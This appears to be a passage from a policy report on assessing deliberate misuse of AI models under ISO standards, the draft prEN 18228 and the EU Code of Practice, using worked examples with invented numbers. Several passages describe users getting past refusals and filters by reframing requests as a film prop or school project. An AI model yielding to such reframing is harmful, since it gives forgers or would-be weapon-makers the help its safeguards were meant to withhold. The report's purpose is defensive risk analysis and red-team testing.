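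### How adversarial risk analysis models the attacker's choice

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis in 2009, applying it mainly to auctions. It falls between the fixed probabilities of the DHS study and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what the others choose.

Game theory has its own difficulties. Its standard solution, the Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. To calculate one, analysts generally assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, considered this assumption unrealistic for counterterrorism, where both sides hide what they know. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, added that game theory tends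 to recommend expensive protection because it assumes the opponent will do as much damage as possible.

Adversarial risk analysis takes the side of one party, the defender, and needs only her own beliefs. She lists her possible defences and the possible attacks. For each pair, she estimates how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be for her. She then chooses the defence *d* that gives the highest value of

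Σₐ π(a) Σₛ p(s | d, a) u(d, s)

where *a* is an attack, *s* is an outcome such as success or failure, *p* is the probability of the outcome, *u* is its value to her, and π(a) is the probability that the attacker chooses attack *a*. If the attacker can see the defence before choosing, π depends on *d* as well.

Up to this point, the formula is ordinary decision theory. The new part is how the defender estimates π. She assumes that the attacker, like her, chooses the option with the highest expected value to him. She doesn't know his values or beliefs, so she represents them with probability distributions. A computer draws one set of values and beliefs at random, finds the best attack for someone who holds them, and repeats this many times. Her estimate of an attack's probability is the share of draws in which it comes out best.

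For the image company, this could be quite simple. Suppose a successful forgery brings in 1,000 euros and asking outright takes 10 euros' worth of time. With the filter in place, route A is worth 0.02 × 1,000 − 10, or 10 euros, to a fraudster. Route B is worth 150 euros minus the cost of the effort of editing the card. The company doesn't know that cost and treats every value from 0 to 200 euros as equally likely. Route B is better if the cost is below 140 euros, which has a probability of 70 per cent. If 70 per cent of the nine people on route A switch, the expected successes come to 1.15, a reduction of 41 per cent.

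The company could run the same calculation for the weaker filter on both routes and compare the results. It could also see which assumption matters most. If free software cut the effort to 50 euros or less, everyone would switch and the reduction would be 23 per cent again.

The method also addresses DHS's complaint about all-knowing terrorists, because the defender can model the attacker as having mistaken beliefs. In Rios and Rios Insua's example about undercover air marshals, the defender considers two classes of hijackers. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she faces a class that can analyse her decision, and she has no information on how the other class would analyse it.

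*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies the idea to companies that face both accidents and attacks. In its model, an unintentional physical threat remains a chance event, while a deliberate cyber threat becomes a decision by an attacker who has seen the preventive controls. A company could therefore keep its existing treatment of accidents, such as misspelled place cards, and change only its treatment of deliberate attackers, such as forgers.

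If the defender and attacker choose at the same time, the defender has to consider what the attacker expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop the chain at the point where the defender has no more information. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reason beyond the second step, except in highly structured games such as chess. They still describe the opponent's action as the hardest quantity to obtain, and say that every version of the method takes significant effort. The method also relies on an assumption about the attacker's motives. Fraudsters want money, so their choices are fairly easy to model, but somebody who wants revenge or fame may not act as the calculation predicts.

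### Can ISO 31000 take in such methods?

Defenders of the standards can reply that none of this is an objection to ISO 31000, which sets out a sequence of steps and leaves the method for each to the organisation. A company can use adversarial risk analysis in the analysis step and still follow the standard fully.

ISO/IEC 23894 works the same way, as Deussen's slides show. The organisation decides on "tools and techniques" when it defines the scope of an assessment. The slides also list "dynamic" and "human and cultural factors" among the principles of ISO 31000, and a company could cite both as reasons to consider what fraudsters will do next.

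IEC 31010, a companion standard, collects risk assessment techniques that organisations can use. Three well-known ones give a fair idea of how well the collection can handle people who adapt.

Scenario analysis means describing possible futures and examining each for risks. The image company's staff might write, "The filter is live. A fraudster has asked for an identity card and been refused. What does he type next?" Someone would probably suggest the film prop within minutes. Scenario analysis is therefore a good way to discover route B, although it does not by itself show how many people would take it.

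Bow-tie analysis puts an unwanted event in the middle of a diagram, here a fraudster obtaining a usable picture of a card. The causes and the controls that should prevent the event are on the left, and the consequences and the controls that should limit the damage are on the right. The filter would be a barrier on route A, and a manager would see at a glance that route B has no barrier. She would also see on the right that a hidden mark in the image, which banks could detect, works against both routes. But the diagram is static, so it doesn't show that a barrier on one route sends more people down the other.

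Fault tree analysis starts from the unwanted event and works backwards through its causes. Branches meet at "and" gates, where every cause is needed, or at "or" gates, where one is enough. For the forged card, routes A and B would meet at an "or" gate. With the filter in place, an analyst who used the old split would enter 0.18 successes a year for route A and 0.15 for route B, for a total of 0.33, which repeats the 83 per cent estimate. Engineers developed the technique for equipment, where a stronger valve does not make a neighbouring pipe more likely to burst. The analyst can still use the tree for forgers, but she has to work out separately how they would now split between the routes.

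### Established methods at AI developers

Researchers have proposed that the companies building the most capable AI models should adopt such techniques. An early review, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), started from IEC 31010, added popular techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recommended ten, including scenario analysis and bow-tie analysis. Koessler and Schuett did not select fault trees, which they thought might be too simplistic on their own for catastrophic risks that involve economics, politics and society as well as technology. They thought variations on fault trees might still be very useful.

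Their criteria included whether a technique applies to societal harm, can account for rare but very severe events, and can handle complex interactions between events. They had no criterion for opponents who adapt, though the catastrophic risks they had in mind included misuse by malicious people. They also left out red-teaming because it was an established information-security technique and outside the scope of their review. Red-teaming is the most direct way to find out what a person does after a refusal, so a developer that adopted only the ten techniques would lack the one best suited to the forgers.

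One of the ten, cross-impact analysis, does come close. Experts estimate how one event would change the probability of others. The image company could ask them how much more common film-prop requests would become once the filter was running, a number missing from the 83 per cent estimate. Koessler and Schuett gave this technique the mildest of their three levels of endorsement, "encouraged". They also warned that all ten together would not be enough, and that developers should also test their models for dangerous capabilities.

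Developers took up such tests, and by 2025 the usual practice was to set a threshold for a dangerous capability and add safeguards when a model crossed it. Critics then pointed out that this measures what the model can do but not the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) credits Campos and colleagues (2025) with the point that a company which doesn't measure the risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it. The image company is in that position if it knows only that its filter blocks nine tenths of outright requests.

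Murray and colleagues, a team whose lead authors mostly work at the non-profit SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The team broke the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. It first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI, then estimated how the four factors change as AI systems get better at two sets of security tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.

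For one of the nine models, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the full set, the team used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the total risk. Depending on the kind of attack, AI led to more attackers, more attempts, more successes or more damage, and none of these four factors dominated. The team advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

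The model improves on a fixed threat estimate because the number of attackers and attempts can rise with the capability of AI. An analyst could make the same factors respond to a safeguard. She would also have to account for attackers switching to another kind of attack, since someone who gives up on one may well try another.

The experts' answers suggest how hard that would be. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as how many people would attack and how often, than about the probability of success. Part of this gap arises because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But these quantities are also the ones that change when people adapt. The simulated experts were more confident than the human ones, especially about highly capable AI, but it would be unwise to assume that their confidence reflects knowledge.

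### What the process permits and what it requires

The objection fails as a claim about what a process based on likelihood and severity can do. ISO 31000 allows a company to estimate the split between the routes after the safeguard and multiply as usual, which gives a sensible answer. If the company cannot estimate the split, the standard also allows it to calculate the best and worst cases, 0.33 and 1.50 successes, and plan for the worst.

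An AI company may have an advantage over the terrorism analysts, who had very few attacks to study. If the image generator runs on the company's own servers, thousands of people may run into the filter in the first week, and the company can look at what they type next. Within a month it could measure switching instead of guessing, at least among people who stay on the service. For common misuse such as forgery, this is probably better than any model of how people behave. It won't work for an attack so rare and harmful that the company must prevent the first one, or for an AI model that people run on their own computers.

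The objection largely holds as a claim about what the standards require. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so it does not require anyone to use any technique. ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to assess foreseeable misuse and the realistic likelihood of its risks, so an auditor could ask whether it is realistic to assume that no fraudster will change his request. But nothing in the standard prompts the auditor to ask this. Both estimates, 83 per cent and 23 per cent, also fit the European draft's definition of risk.

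The freedom to choose a method most benefits organisations whose staff know the methods. In another volume, the National Academies urged DHS to build deep in-house expertise in risk analysis, because pitfalls in the tools sometimes invalidate the results. DHS needed that advice despite its large budget, so a start-up with one compliance officer is unlikely to discover adversarial risk analysis by itself. It is more likely to take the number of attempts from last year's records, multiply by the filter's success rate and record 83 per cent.

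A short requirement would prevent this mistake. For every safeguard against deliberate misuse, the company would have to state how it expects people to respond to it, estimate the risk again on that basis, and have a tester who knows about the safeguard try to get round it. The image company's tester would think of the film prop in perhaps an afternoon.

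## Can the standards describe how an AI model could contribute to a weapon?

A forger can turn a generated picture into a usable identity card with only a little editing, but someone who wants to make a weapon needs far more than a model's answers and does most of the work where the model's provider cannot see it. To judge the risk, the provider has to describe the whole misuse pathway, which is the chain of steps from a person's access to the model, through the help it gives, to the harm.

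A company could describe how an AI model could contribute to a weapon under any of the four standards documents, but none requires a complete description. The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models comes much closer to requiring one.

### What a misuse pathway contains

A usable description has six elements:

- the actor, with the skills, money, equipment and time they have
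- the actor's access to the model, for example through a public chatbot or by downloading it
- the help the model gives beyond what the actor could get from books, search engines or other people
- the steps that remain after the model has helped
- the harm, including who suffers it and on what scale
- the point at which a safeguard acts

The conclusion can depend on the user's skill, what information is already available, which step the model helps with, and where the safeguards act. An answer may be useless to a novice who cannot follow it and to an expert who already knows it, yet valuable to someone with a little training. A model that repeats a library book adds almost nothing, even if the text looks alarming. Help with an easy step matters much less than help with the step where most people fail. A company that doesn't know where its safeguards act may duplicate them on one step and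 leave the next unprotected.

### A biological example

Suppose a man with a biology degree wants to cause an outbreak of disease. He works alone, has some savings and has never handled anything dangerous. He subscribes to a public chatbot, like the one the company in the ISO/IEC 42001 example left out of its management system. He could find general facts in a library, but the chatbot also discusses why his laboratory work is failing, as an experienced colleague would.

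Someone who asks a chatbot for help making a weapon still has to obtain materials, finish the laboratory work and release the weapon before anyone stops him. If he succeeds, thousands of people may fall ill, very few of whom will have heard of the company that provides the chatbot. The chatbot could refuse to help him, the company could notice his questions and close his account, or a supplier could reject his order.

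This example uses invented numbers to show how the elements fit together. Each number is the chance that someone who has completed the previous steps will complete the next one.

| Step | With library and search engine | With the chatbot as well |
|---|---|---|
| Make a workable plan | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obtain materials | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Complete the laboratory work | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Release the result undetected | 0.3 | 0.3 |
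| All four steps | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The chatbot makes the man five times as likely to succeed because it makes him five times as likely to complete the laboratory work. If it had given him a perfect plan instead, his overall chance would only have doubled, so a company that tested its model on planning alone would miss the greater danger.

### How much of the example the standards cover

In the table below, "demands" means that a company following the text must describe the element. For ISO/IEC 23894 and TS 25568, which are guidance and set no requirements, the equivalent is "recommends". "Allows" means that the element fits under an existing provision but the text does not prompt the company to describe it. "Leaves out" means that the element does not fit naturally under any provision.

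| Element | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 | TS 25568 (2024 outline) | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and resources | Allows | Allows | Recommends in part, by naming malicious users | Allows |
| Access to the model | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Help beyond other sources | Leaves out | Leaves out | Recommends in part, by mentioning lower barriers | Leaves out |
| Remaining steps | Allows | Leaves out | Leaves out | Demands a risk scenario, in any amount of detail |
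| Harm | Recommends | Demands | Recommends | Demands |
| Point at which a safeguard acts | Allows | Allows | Leaves out | Allows |

The entries for prEN 18228 are based on its definitions and clause headings, because the free sample shows nothing else for most of the process. The committee draft of TS 25568 may well contain more than the outline.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a single line such as "someone uses the chatbot to make a weapon" could meet the requirement to assess foreseeable misuse. A tester given only this line would not know whether to pose as an untrained teenager or a biologist, or whether to spend an hour or a month on the attempt.

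Only the outline of TS 25568, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, mentions the actor's skills, in a warning about malicious users "without specialized training". The man in the example has some training, so a company that modelled its test user on this phrase would test for the wrong person. A biologist who lacks one practical skill may be more dangerous than a complete beginner, because he can use good advice.

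The most serious gap is the third element, the help beyond other sources. A standard for ladders doesn't need it, because the falls it covers couldn't happen without the ladder. With information, the added risk depends almost entirely on this comparison. Under ISO/IEC 23894 or prEN 18228, the company could record a 0.015 chance of success without noting that the library already accounts for 0.003 of it. It could also wrongly dismiss the risk because "all of this is on the internet", without checking whether someone could use the internet to find out why his experiment failed.

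ISO's outline doesn't compare a chatbot with a textbook or a search engine. It comes close when it mentions a lower barrier to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information, but access to information is only one barrier, and the man's main obstacle is practical skill. The outline's entry on malicious use compares generative AI with older AI that could only improve existing code.

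prEN 18228 does best on the remaining steps, since it separates a hazard from the risk scenario, the hazardous situation and the harm. The company could record the chatbot's skill as a laboratory adviser as the hazard, the man's project as the scenario, a crowd at the place of release as the hazardous situation, and illness and death as the harm. The fit is a little awkward, because the crowd is exposed to a disease rather than to a chatbot. The company could solve this by listing the disease as a second hazard.

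The man's whole project then has to fit into the scenario. One provider might write a page listing the obstacles and the chance of overcoming each, while another might write only "a malicious user develops a pathogen". Both have identified a scenario, but only the first can see that the laboratory work is where the model matters.

Under all four texts, the company can list its safeguards without saying which step each one interrupts. Suppose it has taught the model to refuse dangerous questions and installed a filter that blocks them. These count as two controls, but the man may get past both by describing his work as a school project, much as the forgers asked for a film prop. A check for accounts that send many related questions would act at a different point, and might catch him even if each question looked innocent.

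### Rare, very large harms to strangers

The chatbot company in the earlier example accepted any risk it expected to occur less than once in ten years. Suppose 20 people like the biologist try in that time, and that one success would kill 10,000 people. Without the chatbot, the expected number of successes is 0.06 and the expected number of deaths is 600. With the chatbot, these rise to 0.30 successes and 3,000 deaths. The chatbot therefore adds 2,400 expected deaths, but the company could still accept the risk under its own criterion because both rates are below one success in ten years.

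A criterion that combined frequency with severity would catch this, but ISO/IEC 42001 and prEN 18228 both leave the criterion to the company.

Splitting the risk into many small scenarios can also hide it. If a company examines ten routes to an attack and expects 0.03 successes from each, it may accept all ten, although the expected total is 0.30. prEN 18228 addresses this by requiring the provider to evaluate the overall residual risk as well as each remaining risk, and one subclause covers the criteria for the overall evaluation. A company that followed it properly would have to consider the routes together.

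People learn very slowly from experience that they have misjudged the chance of a rare event. The probability of ten years without a successful attack would be about 94 per cent if each attempt had a 0.003 chance of success, and about 74 per cent if that chance were 0.015. A decade without a successful attack is therefore weak evidence about which estimate is right, so the company needs evidence from tests before any attack occurs.

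The company would also bear only a small share of the loss. Suppose an outbreak costs society 50 billion euros and the company is worth 2 billion. Even if the courts held it fully liable, it could lose no more than that 2 billion, or 4 per cent of the damage. A company that measured risk by the effect on its own finances, as the ISO 31000 definition allows, would spend far too little on prevention.

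### Recital 110 and the risks named in the Code

The AI Act deals with weapons mainly in its rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on those models.

Recital 110 of the Act, printed in full in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, refers to "potential intentional misuse" as a risk that international approaches have identified. It mentions CBRN risks, including ways a model could lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons. It also mentions offensive cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The recital lists conditions that influence systemic risk, including a model's access to tools, how its provider releases it, and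 whether somebody could remove its safeguards.

The recital's wording comes much closer to describing a misuse pathway than the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse does. "Barriers to entry" implies an actor who faces obstacles and a model that removes some of them. But a recital explains a law and creates no duties by itself, so providers need something more exact to work from.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides much of this. It cites recital 110 as part of the legal basis for identifying risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

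Companies that sign the Code must always assess four systemic risks. Appendix 1.4 of the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lists CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyber offence, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The CBRN entry covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increase the damage they could do, at any stage from a weapon's design to its use.

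The Code would have required the chatbot company that thought only of homework and insults to consider more than those. Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to assess the four named risks, even if it would not have identified them itself. The company must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of capabilities and circumstances that could cause them. The list includes the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model.

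### From a scenario to a decision

The Code covers all six elements, although it doesn't present them as one list.

| Element | Place in the Code | What the signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and resources | Appendices 1.3.3 and 3.2 | Consider malicious actors, and test with at least their skill at getting answers from the model |
| Access to the model | Appendix 1.3.3 and Measure 5.1 | Take account of how it releases and distributes the model |
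| Help beyond other sources | Appendix 1.4 and Measure 3.2 | Assess whether the model lowers barriers; studies of human users are one suggested method |
| Remaining steps | Measures 2.2 and 3.3 | Develop scenarios and model the pathways to harm |
| Harm | Measure 3.4 | Estimate its probability and severity |
| Point at which a safeguard acts | Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 | Use safeguards that withstand attack, and test how well they work |

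Under Measure 2.2, the company writes scenarios for each risk, and the example of the biologist could be one of them. The company must then gather general evidence under Measure 3.1, for instance from scientific papers, past incidents and interviews with experts, and evaluate the model itself under Measure 3.2.

Suggested methods for this evaluation include question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies. In an uplift study, researchers give similar tasks to people with and without access to the model. The company might recruit 80 biology graduates, give half of them the chatbot, and ask everyone to complete a harmless laboratory task that requires the same kind of skill. If 4 of 40 succeed without the chatbot and 20 of 40 with it, the company has evidence for the 0.1 and 0.5 in the table above.

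The graduates without the chatbot should still have books and a search engine, or the chatbot's measured effect would include help that anyone can already get. Even a good study is an approximation, because volunteers work for an afternoon or a week, while a determined person may work for a year. But it measures the element that is mostly missing from the four standards documents.

Under Appendix 3.2, testers must also be as able as the relevant misuse actors to draw out what the model can do. A tester who accepts the first refusal does not meet this requirement if the biologist would try fifty rewordings or retrain a downloaded copy. Where appropriate, testing teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that they can assess its capabilities separately from its refusals.

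The next step is risk modelling under Measure 3.3, which the Code's glossary defines as a structured process for "specifying pathways" through which a risk could become real. The table of four steps is a very simple risk model. Murray and colleagues' nine models of cyberattacks are more thorough, and the same six elements suit the Code's category of cyber offence. Fewer steps may remain in a cyberattack, because an AI system that can run software can carry out part of the attack itself, whereas it cannot do the biologist's laboratory work through a chat window.

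Measure 3.4 of the Code then requires the company to estimate probability and severity. The standards use the same two quantities, so the Code differs from them in the evidence the company has to gather first.

Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it must define "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels based on what a model can do. For biological misuse, the lowest tier might cover models that help no more than a search engine does, a middle tier models that at least double the success rate of trained volunteers, and the highest tier models that let complete beginners succeed. The company must define at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, so that it knows what to watch for.

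It also has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, improvements to the model after testing, and people who get round its safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent rule for a particular model.

The Code also sets a higher standard for methods. prEN 18228 defines the state of the art by generally accepted good practice, with a note that this need not include research at an experimental stage. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The difference matters for weapons misuse because good tests are new and change quickly. Under the European draft, a company could reasonably call an established set of exam questions state of the art. Under the Code, it would have to consider whether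 it would learn more from an uplift study.

### What the company would have to report

A signatory sets out its general approach in a framework and its findings about a particular model in a Model Report. METR (2025), a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, outlined such a framework and marked which parts come from the Code. The outline includes safety margins, events that trigger a new assessment, and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

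The company would have to describe the biologist's scenario specifically in its Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe the results of its risk modelling, its estimates, and how people's use of the model might differ from its assumptions. The report must also explain how the testers got the model to perform, and include all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator who read the samples could notice, for example, that the "biologist" in the tests had stopped after one question.

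The company also has to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability. In the example, the figure without safeguards is 0.30 expected successes in ten years. If the safeguards prevent the chatbot from helping in three cases out of four, the figure falls to 0.12. The safeguards then look valuable but incomplete, because the risk is still twice the 0.06 that the library alone would give. The statement "our filter blocks 75 per cent of dangerous requests" would conceal this remaining increase.

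Measure 7.2 adds two requirements that the four standards lack in this form. The company must justify in detail why it considers the risk acceptable, and must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For the chatbot, these might include somebody publishing a reliable way around its refusals, or the company giving the model access to new tools. If either happens, Measure 7.6 requires an updated report.

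The Code also separates the people who assess the risk from those who sell the product. One way to meet Measure 8.1 is to put the monitoring of systemic risk under a senior manager who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this measure as the part of its commitment that most needs clarification. If the rule had applied to the chatbot company, the manager who signed off the nerve-agent risk could not also have been responsible for the sales target.

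The company sends its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can use a public link or a secure channel, so outsiders may never see the full version. Some secrecy is reasonable for weapons misuse, because a report that explained exactly which steps the model makes easier would help people trying to build a weapon as well as the regulator.

### Thresholds remain the provider's choice

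The Code partly shares the standards' weakness, because it too lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. It names the risk of biological attack but does not set a limit on how much help with one is acceptable.

Suppose one provider requires stronger safeguards if a model doubles a trained person's chance of success, and another requires them only if it multiplies that chance by ten. The chatbot in the example raises the chance fivefold, so the first provider would have to strengthen the safeguards and the second could release it as it is. Both limits are measurable, but estimates may also be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical", and those words can mean different things in different companies.

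The Code's glossary describes the outside attackers that a provider should expect to try to steal the model. They are comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on one operation. The glossary gives no such profile for somebody who misuses the model to make a weapon. A provider can therefore choose a weak actor for its scenario and truthfully report that the actor failed. Shared profiles, such as a beginner with 1,000 euros and a trained biologist with 50,000, would make results easier to compare.

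A provider does not need independent evaluators if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search. The first exception saves work on minor updates. The second is harder to defend for biological risk, where qualified evaluators are scarce and their opinion is especially valuable.

Still, the provider has less freedom under the Code than under ISO/IEC 42001. It must explain how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can examine the explanation. The auditor in the earlier example could not reject the chatbot company's criteria, but the AI Office could at least challenge a weak justification for a tenfold limit.

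### Forecasting the next tier

A provider that discovers a dangerous ability only when it tests a finished model may have no suitable safeguard ready. Measure 1.1 therefore requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts. Signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

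For the chatbot company, a useful forecast might be a 20 per cent chance of reaching the "complete beginners" tier within a year and a 60 per cent chance within two. If a reliable system for checking customers takes nine months to build, the company should probably start building it now.

A provider needs to know when its own model will pass a particular test, which depends on its training plans and on where it has set the tier. Outside forecasts can help, but they usually estimate harm in the world instead. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard launched in September 2026, combines weekly forecasts by several advanced AI models. It covers biological and cyber risks and also estimates how they would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected.

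Estimates of harm also vary widely. The announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an estimate of a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within a few decades. It contrasted this with experts' estimates of a 0.3 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2 per cent chance by 2050. The figures do not contradict each other directly, because they cover different events and periods. But a company free to choose between such different estimates could justify almost any level of precaution.

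Signatories discussed related problems with the AI Office on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The AI Office explained how providers can improve their risk assessments by analysing how people use a released model. Providers could use such data to check whether real users are getting more help than the testers did, which would be a reason to move a forecast to an earlier date.

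The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, under which some providers' frameworks may let them go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

The example shows why that caution is justified. Suppose a rival's chatbot already raises the chance of completing the laboratory work to 0.45, so the biologist's overall chance is 0.0135. The company's own chatbot would raise the overall chance to 0.015, which is only 11 per cent more than with the rival's chatbot but five times the chance with the library. If each company counts the other's product among the "other sources", both can claim to add very little, and neither takes responsibility for the fivefold increase. A Model Report should therefore give both comparisons.

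### Does a general standard need to name weapons?

Defenders of the international standards can fairly reply that a hospital using AI to schedule appointments has no use for a clause on pathogens. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the rules it supports, so they could be more specific than the writers of a general standard can be.

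A general duty can also cover weapons without mentioning them. If a company knows that its model gives expert advice on laboratory work, biological misuse is foreseeable, so ISO/IEC 42001 already requires the company to assess it. Lists of specific dangers also become outdated, and a company that has checked four named dangers might not look for others.

This argument justifies leaving out the list of weapons, but not the method. The six elements are general enough that the company with the voice-copying app could use them to describe a caller who has a recording of somebody's grandchild, and the hospital could use them to establish quickly that its appointment system gives criminals no useful help. A standard could require the six elements only when misuse might cause death or very serious harm to many people, without naming any weapon.

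Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the Code's provisions. At present, a provider could use ISO/IEC 42001 for parts of its record-keeping and for assigning responsibilities, but it would have to work from the Code for the scenario, the uplift study and the risk tiers.

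## Do the standards give general-purpose models a presumption of conformity?

As of December 2026, a company that provides a general-purpose model gains no presumption of conformity by following ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001, or the drafts TS 25568 and prEN 18228. Signing the Code of Practice doesn't provide one either. The AI Act allows such a presumption for models, but the Commission has not yet requested a standard that could provide it.

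A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who then have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's FAQ on standards. Suppose the AI Office doubts that the chatbot company in the weapons example has assessed biological misuse properly. Without a presumption, the company has to convince the Office that it has. With one, the company would only have to show that it followed the standard, and the Office would then have to show that the company had still fallen short of the law. The Office might be able to do so, for instance with its own test results. Such a dispute could now arise, because the rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

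### What Articles 40, 53 and 55 allow

The general rule in Article 40(1) of the Act gives the presumption to "high-risk AI systems or general-purpose AI models" that conform to harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). A company that conforms to only part of a standard gains the presumption for that part. The presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the duty in question.

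Article 55 sets out the duties relevant to misuse of the most capable models. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and tampering.

The second paragraph, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, gives providers three ways to show that they have done this. They may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published", or follow a harmonised standard, which gives them a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 53(4) offers the same options for the ordinary duties of all general-purpose model providers, such as keeping technical documentation.

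### From a request to a citation

A model provider could use the presumption only after five conditions were met.

A standard can be harmonised only if the Commission requests it and the European standards bodies accept the request. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards for all the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties of model providers. The words "as applicable" arguably leave the Commission some freedom over whether to request model standards.

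The standards bodies then have to write a text that satisfies the request. The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), requires a standard on risk management to use the Act's definition of risk and cover every element of Article 9. The standard may not contradict any definition in the Act and, where applicable, must contain testing methods and criteria that somebody else can verify.

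Next, the Commission has to assess the finished text and approve it. During drafting, its AI Office takes part in the working groups and continuously assesses whether the standards meet the request, according to JTC 21 slides published by the Council of the European Union.

The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that, if the final assessment is positive, it adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts with this publication.

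The cited standard also has to cover the duty in dispute. A chatbot company that followed a cited standard on documentation would still have to prove that it had assessed weapons misuse.

The procedure may change. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed setting clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and using interim outputs to support conformity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes the proposal as a new regulation that would repeal the current one. Interim outputs could help companies that are waiting for a late standard, but nobody is yet working on a harmonised standard for models.

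### Why Annex ZA matters for misuse

An annex near the end of a cited standard, usually numbered ZA, shows what the standard covers. Under the request, this annex must match the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements and list any relevant requirement that the standard covers only partly or not at all. The standard must also separate the clauses a company needs for legal compliance from those it doesn't.

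How useful prEN 18228 is against deliberate misuse could depend on the annex to the final standard. If the annex matches clause 6.2.2, on reasonably foreseeable misuse, to the duty in Article 9, a provider that follows the clause will gain a presumption of conformity on such misuse. If the annex lists misuse as uncovered, the provider will have to prove that it complies on misuse, even if it followed every other clause.

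The request also does not allow a standard to claim coverage of a legal requirement merely by referring to another standard that addresses it. prEN 18228 relies on a separate draft for logging, transparency and human oversight, so a company that follows only prEN 18228 should not expect a presumption of conformity on those subjects.

If a standard defines a term differently from the Act without contradicting it, the foreword and the annex must indicate the difference, and the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails.

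A presumption of conformity also makes loose wording in a standard more harmful. Suppose a software company satisfies clause 6.2.2 with a short list of careless mistakes that its customers might make. Before the standard is cited, the company would have to persuade an authority that the list was good enough for Article 9, but after citation the authority would have to prove that it wasn't.

### The requests cover only high-risk systems

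The Commission has made two requests for standards under the Act, M/593 and M/613. It adopted M/593 in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and replaced it with M/613 in June 2025 to reflect the final law and set a new deadline.

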